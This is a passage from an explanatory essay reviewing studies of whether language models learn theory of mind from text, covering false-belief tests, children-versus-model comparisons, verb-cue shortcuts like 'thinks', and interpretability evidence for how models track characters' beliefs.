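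The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, the researchers cannot interpret some of its output, and the part of each vector that it describes accounts for at most 10% of the variation. Anthropic built the models and ran the study, but it also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which includes a partial replication on another developer's model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, point out that nothing in the architecture or the training explicitly requires a workspace. They think one appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. That may be right, but they explained the workspace after it was found, and nobody had derived it from the loss formula beforehand.

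### Why a failed test doesn't prove absence

Even if testing a model is the only way to find out what it has learned, a negative result doesn't prove that an ability is missing, because a particular test may not bring it out. Van Duijn and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-3 did badly on a story about a character with a mistaken belief, although another researcher had reported better results. They think the difference was probably due to the format, because they had asked open questions while he had let the model complete a sentence.

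Base models are especially easy to underestimate in this way, so van Duijn and colleagues gave them the questions as unfinished sentences, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the".

Even when researchers look inside a network, they can miss information by looking for it in the wrong form. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes on the Othello network, but these were wrong about more than a fifth of the squares, so the network seemed to encode the board in some complicated way. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "the opponent's", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly, because the network encoded whose piece was on each square rather than its color.

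A model can also give a wrong answer about information it is using at that moment. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Someone who saw only the first answer would conclude that the model couldn't recognise Spanish.

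Failures still count for something, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that a researcher gives an ability a 50% chance of being present. If it is present, any one test format brings it out 60% of the time, and if it is absent, the model always fails. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.29.$$

After failures in three unrelated formats, it is 0.06. So a single failed test doesn't settle whether a model lacks an ability, but failures on several different tests are fairly strong evidence that it does. The formats have to differ substantially, because if a base model treats a question as the start of a quiz, three rewordings of that question will all fail for the same reason.

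Van Dijk and his co-authors recommend paraphrasing each item, sampling several answers to it and recording the model's confidence, since a wrong answer given with 51% confidence is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than one given with 99%. Researchers can also train the model briefly on examples of the task. This often reveals an ability that prompts missed, but, as with a large probe, enough examples may teach the model the ability that the researcher was trying to find.

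## Have models also acquired theory of mind from text?

Van Duijn and colleagues raised the by-catch question in their study of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gives the main reason to expect models to acquire this ability from text. Stories are full of characters who disagree or are mistaken, so a model that tracked what each character believed should predict the text better. But words that depend on a character's mistake are presumably much rarer than pronouns, and simpler cues may often predict those words just as well.

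### The ball in the box

Psychologists usually test children for theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her own basket. Sally comes back, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for the ball. The right answer is the box, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. If Sally had seen the move, the child could answer correctly just by saying where the ball is.

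In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an early version of the test, which used a story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the 3- to 4-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

The Sally-Anne story is famous, so a language model's training data may include it along with the answer. The model can then pass the test from memory, which is easier than working out the answer. Researchers call such test items leaked or contaminated.

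### Eleven models and 73 children

Van Duijn and colleagues tested four base models (Falcon, LLaMA, GPT-3's original "davinci" version and BLOOM) and seven instruction-tuned ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three tests:

- *Sally-Anne*, in two versions. One is the story about the ball. The other asks for a second-order belief, a belief about somebody's belief. An ice-cream man tells both Sally and Anne that he is moving his van, but Sally doesn't know that he told Anne. The question is where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream.
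- *Strange Stories*, seven situations in which people don't mean what they say. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The question is whether that is true, and why she says it.
- *Imposing Memory*, two long stories with true-or-false questions. Some stack up mental states, as in "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store". Others require only remembering facts.

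The researchers rewrote the first two tests at two levels, in case the models had seen the original items in training. At the first level, they changed only details such as names and objects. At the second, they wrote a completely new story about the same kind of mental state. They had never published their version of Imposing Memory, so they left it unchanged.

The 37 children aged 7 to 8 took the first two tests, and the 36 aged 9 to 10 took Imposing Memory. These were the main results:

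| Test | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first-order | three of four above the children | most well above the children |
| Sally-Anne, second-order | at or below the children | only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 above the children |
| Strange Stories | mostly below, but above on the hardest items (except Falcon) | several large models level with the children or above, GPT-4 nearly perfect |
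| Imposing Memory | all below | almost all below, GPT-4 above on the harder questions about mental states |

On average across the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while the largest instruction-tuned models exceeded it. But GPT-3.5 and even GPT-4 scored well below the children when a question about a second-order belief came in a completely new story.

On the Sally-Anne test, the children averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story and 0.225 on the second-order one, far below what one would expect at their age. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and the explanation counted for two of the three points. A model that beat them on the first-order story hadn't necessarily done well, which makes GPT-4's failure on the new second-order stories more informative.

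### What instruction tuning might add

These results complicate the by-catch reading, because the ability may come from human feedback rather than word prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues note that people reward children for cooperating in conversation, which involves considering what the other person knows and wants. They suggest that instruction tuning, which similarly rewards answers that suit the user, may strengthen a model's ability to take someone else's perspective.

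The paper also considers a rival explanation, that the base models had the knowledge but couldn't show it in the format of the test. It cites evidence that models learn most of their abilities during self-supervised training, and that tuning teaches them to apply what they know. The experiment gave the base models unfinished sentences to complete and supplied the right answer before asking for the reason, but the gap remained. The paper suggests that the long prompts in Imposing Memory may have been a further obstacle.

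Their comparison can't show whether tuning helps, because most of the tuned models also differ from the base models in size and training text. The only matched pair is the 7-billion-parameter Falcon and its tuned version, which failed every second-order question. GPT-3 and its tuned version are nearly a matched pair. The base version beat the children on the first-order story, while the tuned version did badly on the Sally-Anne test. Neither pair shows a benefit from tuning on this test, but two pairs are far too few for a general conclusion.

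### Forty tasks, all or nothing

In a 2024 paper in the journal PNAS, Kosinski tested 11 models on 40 new tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories. Half of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern, and the others involve a container with a misleading label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete two sentences, one about what is in the bag and one in which Sam tells a friend what she has found.

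A model that always answered as if characters were mistaken would get this story right. So each task also has three controls in which Sam's belief is true, because she looks into the bag, the label is correct or a cousin tells her what is inside. Swapping popcorn and chocolate in the story and its controls turns four scenarios into eight. A model solved a task only if it got both sentences right in all eight, 16 answers in total. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would succeed on average once in 65,536 attempts.

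GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after the stories were revised in response to reviewers' suggestions, and 20% once the controls were added. ChatGPT-3.5 also solved 20% with the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

As Schaeffer and colleagues argued about other abilities, all-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a leap. With 16 independent answers per task,

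$$0.904^{16} \approx 0.20, \qquad 0.982^{16} \approx 0.75,$$

so an improvement from 90% to 98% on single answers would be enough to go from 20% to 75% of tasks. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to the gap between these models.

Kosinski proposes that an ability resembling theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. He cites a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two kinds of task as evidence of a single underlying ability. But almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across 11 models ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The three best models were all instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that word prediction produced the ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 are base models and solved none of the tasks, but they are also very small.

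### Eight altered stories

Ullman (2023) soon replied to Kosinski's first preprint, from February 2023. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* took two of the stories and altered each in four ways that should change the answer. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer. The middle column is for sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the last is for sentences about what the character likes or does, such as "John will look for the cat in the".

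| Alteration | Wrong after "believes" or "thinks" (%) | Wrong after the other sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam can't read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 63 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97 | 74 |
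| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261. It has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply, even though its average is over 99%.

Kosinski replies that a few chosen failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a model may get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the point about transparency. They changed the story step by step and concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. That failure is a gap in common sense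 about seeing, which is separate from theory of mind, although theory of mind relies on it.

This reply doesn't explain every result in the table, because no fact about materials explains why Sam would believe a label that she wrote herself and knows to be false. Ullman's results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 often matched these stories to a familiar pattern, but they don't show that GPT-4 did the same. GPT-4 passed most of the controls that Kosinski added later, including ones in which somebody tells the character the truth.

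In the PNAS letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) think it likely, given the sudden jump in newer models' performance, that developers trained them specifically on theory-of-mind tasks. They predict that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs where there are none, for example when the container is transparent. They also point out that people who have theory of mind wrote the training text and gave the feedback, so models might pass by recognising patterns in what those people produced. To rule this out, they recommend tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects. The letter reports no experiment.

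### Newer tests

Later results are mixed. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT-4 and LLaMA2 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but badly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that the speaker doesn't realise is hurtful. LLaMA2 beat people only on faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that both faux pas results were misleading. LLaMA2 seemed to answer by default that characters were ignorant, while GPT-4's answers seemed overly cautious about drawing that conclusion.

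Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 matched adults on handwritten questions about beliefs within beliefs, and beat them at the sixth level. This contrasts with the failures on new second-order stories in the 2023 study. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a more demanding test of whether the model has a coherent and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observe in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the growing number of tests has not brought agreement.

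Two studies of open models are more informative for the by-catch question, because researchers can check the models' size and training. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 such models, both base and instruction-tuned, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They used 12 stories about somebody moving an object, each in 16 versions. The main character sees the move in only half of the versions. The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentions the object's two locations, and whether it ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the".

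Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and people 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning had no significant effect. The top group included both the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, so a model could do as well on these stories as any of the 41 without human feedback.

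### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 story versions to 17 open models. For OLMo 2, whose training text is public, they searched the text and ruled out that it contained the stories. These are the percentages of right answers for the base models at the end of their main training:

| OLMo 2 parameters | "goes to get", false belief | "goes to get", true belief | "thinks", false belief | "thinks", true belief |
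|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 77.1 | 29.2 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 18.8 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 75.0 | 97.9 | 35.4 |

The model with 13 billion parameters usually named the object's old place in stories with "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The model with 7 billion nearly always named the new place in stories with "goes to get". Judged only on false-belief stories with "thinks", the two largest models would seem to have near-perfect theory of mind.

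A simple calculation separates this habit from sensitivity to what the character saw. Let $a_F$ be accuracy on false-belief stories and $a_T$ accuracy on true-belief stories. The old place is right in the former and wrong in the latter, so the difference in how often the model names it is

$$d = a_F - (1 - a_T) = a_F + a_T - 1.$$

If the model gives the same answer whatever the character saw, $d$ is 0, and if it is always right, $d$ is 1. For the largest model, $d$ is 0.58 with "goes to get" and 0.33 with "thinks". For the 13-billion-parameter model, the values are 0.44 and 0.13, and for the smallest model both are close to zero. The larger base models therefore responded to what the character had seen, but "thinks" weakened that response.

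Ordinary usage may explain why. Somebody who knows that Bo went to the shop would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", not "Alex thinks that Bo went". So "thinks" suggests that the belief may be wrong, and a model can learn this cue from text. Trott and colleagues found that the cue affected people about as strongly as it affected the average model, but that what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. The cue could also have contributed to Ullman's results, since in all eight of his stories the wrong answer was more probable after "believes" or "thinks".

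To test whether the verb causes the errors, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal vectors of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the wording of the final sentence, and averaged the difference between the model's vectors at the last word. This gave them a "think" vector $v$, which they added to or subtracted from the vectors for a story that had played no part in computing it:

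$$h' = h + \lambda v, \qquad \lambda = 1 \text{ or } -1.$$

Adding $v$ in the middle layers for prompts with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories. Subtracting $v$ for prompts with "thinks" had the opposite effect. This is good causal evidence for the shortcut, though it comes from one tuned model.

The base OLMo 2 models produced unwarranted false beliefs after ordinary word prediction, on stories that their training text didn't contain. That text may well have contained the classic Sally-Anne story, so word prediction alone can produce an exaggerated pattern. This counts against the test that Pang and colleagues proposed, which takes such mistakes as a sign that developers trained a model specifically on false-belief tasks.

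Kouwenhoven and colleagues think a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it is equally accurate on true and false beliefs. That seems too strict, because adults also find true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the difference is much smaller than in the models.

The study also tested the idea that tuning works like a reward for cooperation, with mixed results. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models overall and depended less on the verb, but models trained further for step-by-step reasoning depended on it more. In the largest OLMo 2, training after word prediction clearly lowered accuracy on true-belief stories. Together with Trott's result, this suggests that tuning isn't the main source of these models' ability to handle false beliefs.

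The ability came much later in OLMo 2's training than grammar did. Accuracy on the false-belief stories first rose above chance after 12.5% of the training text, long after the model had passed 80% on the sentence pairs in BLiMP, and it kept fluctuating. (The paper dates the BLiMP result to 0.05% of the text and says that false beliefs took about 25 times as long. The ratio of those figures is 250, so one of the numbers must be wrong.)

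None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, and the scores for GPT-4 are now history.

### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Test scores can't show whether a model follows a character's knowledge or uses a shortcut that the controls happened to miss. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, therefore looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. According to the researchers, the model answers as follows:

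1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup together with the marker for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their markers to the end of the prompt and uses them to find the matching drink's marker.
4. It uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

They call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks", because attention heads at the end of the prompt attend back to information the model stored earlier. The markers play much the same role as the tags Feng and Steinhardt found for binding people to cities.

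The most convincing evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup came first and the drinks were different, so that the right answer was "tea". They then copied the vector at the end of this prompt into the same place in the original prompt. Copying it after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea", as one would expect if the vector held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts but is the first drink in the original story. The vector in those layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word.

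Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses that sentence to add them to what Bob knows. Patching the vectors at that sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

This is detailed evidence of a general method for answering such questions, but it has limits as evidence that theory of mind is a by-catch of word prediction. All three models were instruction-tuned, so the mechanism may not come from word prediction alone. The researchers analysed only stories where the model had answered correctly, so they can't tell how often the mechanism works. The stories also state who can see whom, whereas in the Sally-Anne story the model has to work out that Sally can't see the ball from another room.

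A follow-up, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), distinguishes where a model stores an answer from a "router" that selects between what a character believes and what is true. The paper leaves open whether this amounts to representing beliefs in a fuller sense.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes an automated research system and its experiments on the Pythia base models. The system identified two groups of attention heads involved in questions about beliefs and found that they develop gradually during self-supervised training. Adjusting these heads raised scores by 15.3 percentage points in the 410-million-parameter model, 8.8 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 3.5 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while hints in the prompt raised them by at most 3.1. This shows that the heads affect the answers, but the adjustment pushes the model towards the kind of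 belief that the question requires, and the model may not choose correctly without it.

### Four checks for an untaught ability

The disputes over theory of mind suggest what researchers should check before they claim that a model acquired any ability as by-catch.

1. *New items.* Changing the names in a famous story isn't enough, as GPT-4's results on the rewritten second-order stories show. Ideally, researchers also search the training text for the items, which is possible only if the developer has published it. Even then, the text may contain other stories with the same plot.
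2. *Matched controls.* Each item needs a near-identical partner with a different answer. Without true-belief controls, davinci-003 would have scored 60% on Kosinski's revised tasks instead of 20%. The wording of the question needs a control too, because "thinks" and "goes to get" can give opposite impressions of the same model.
3. *Base and tuned versions of the same model.* Comparing different models mixes up tuning with size and training text. The base version should get the questions as text to complete, so that a failure doesn't just reflect the format. If it passes, human feedback can't be the explanation.
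4. *A causal mechanism.* Researchers should change the internal state that supposedly carries the ability and check that the answers change as predicted. They should do this in a base model and include stories that it gets wrong. Prakash and colleagues met the first of these demands but used tuned models and only correct answers. *Mechanist* used base models, but the largest it reports had 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than the OLMo 2 models that clearly responded to what a character had seen.
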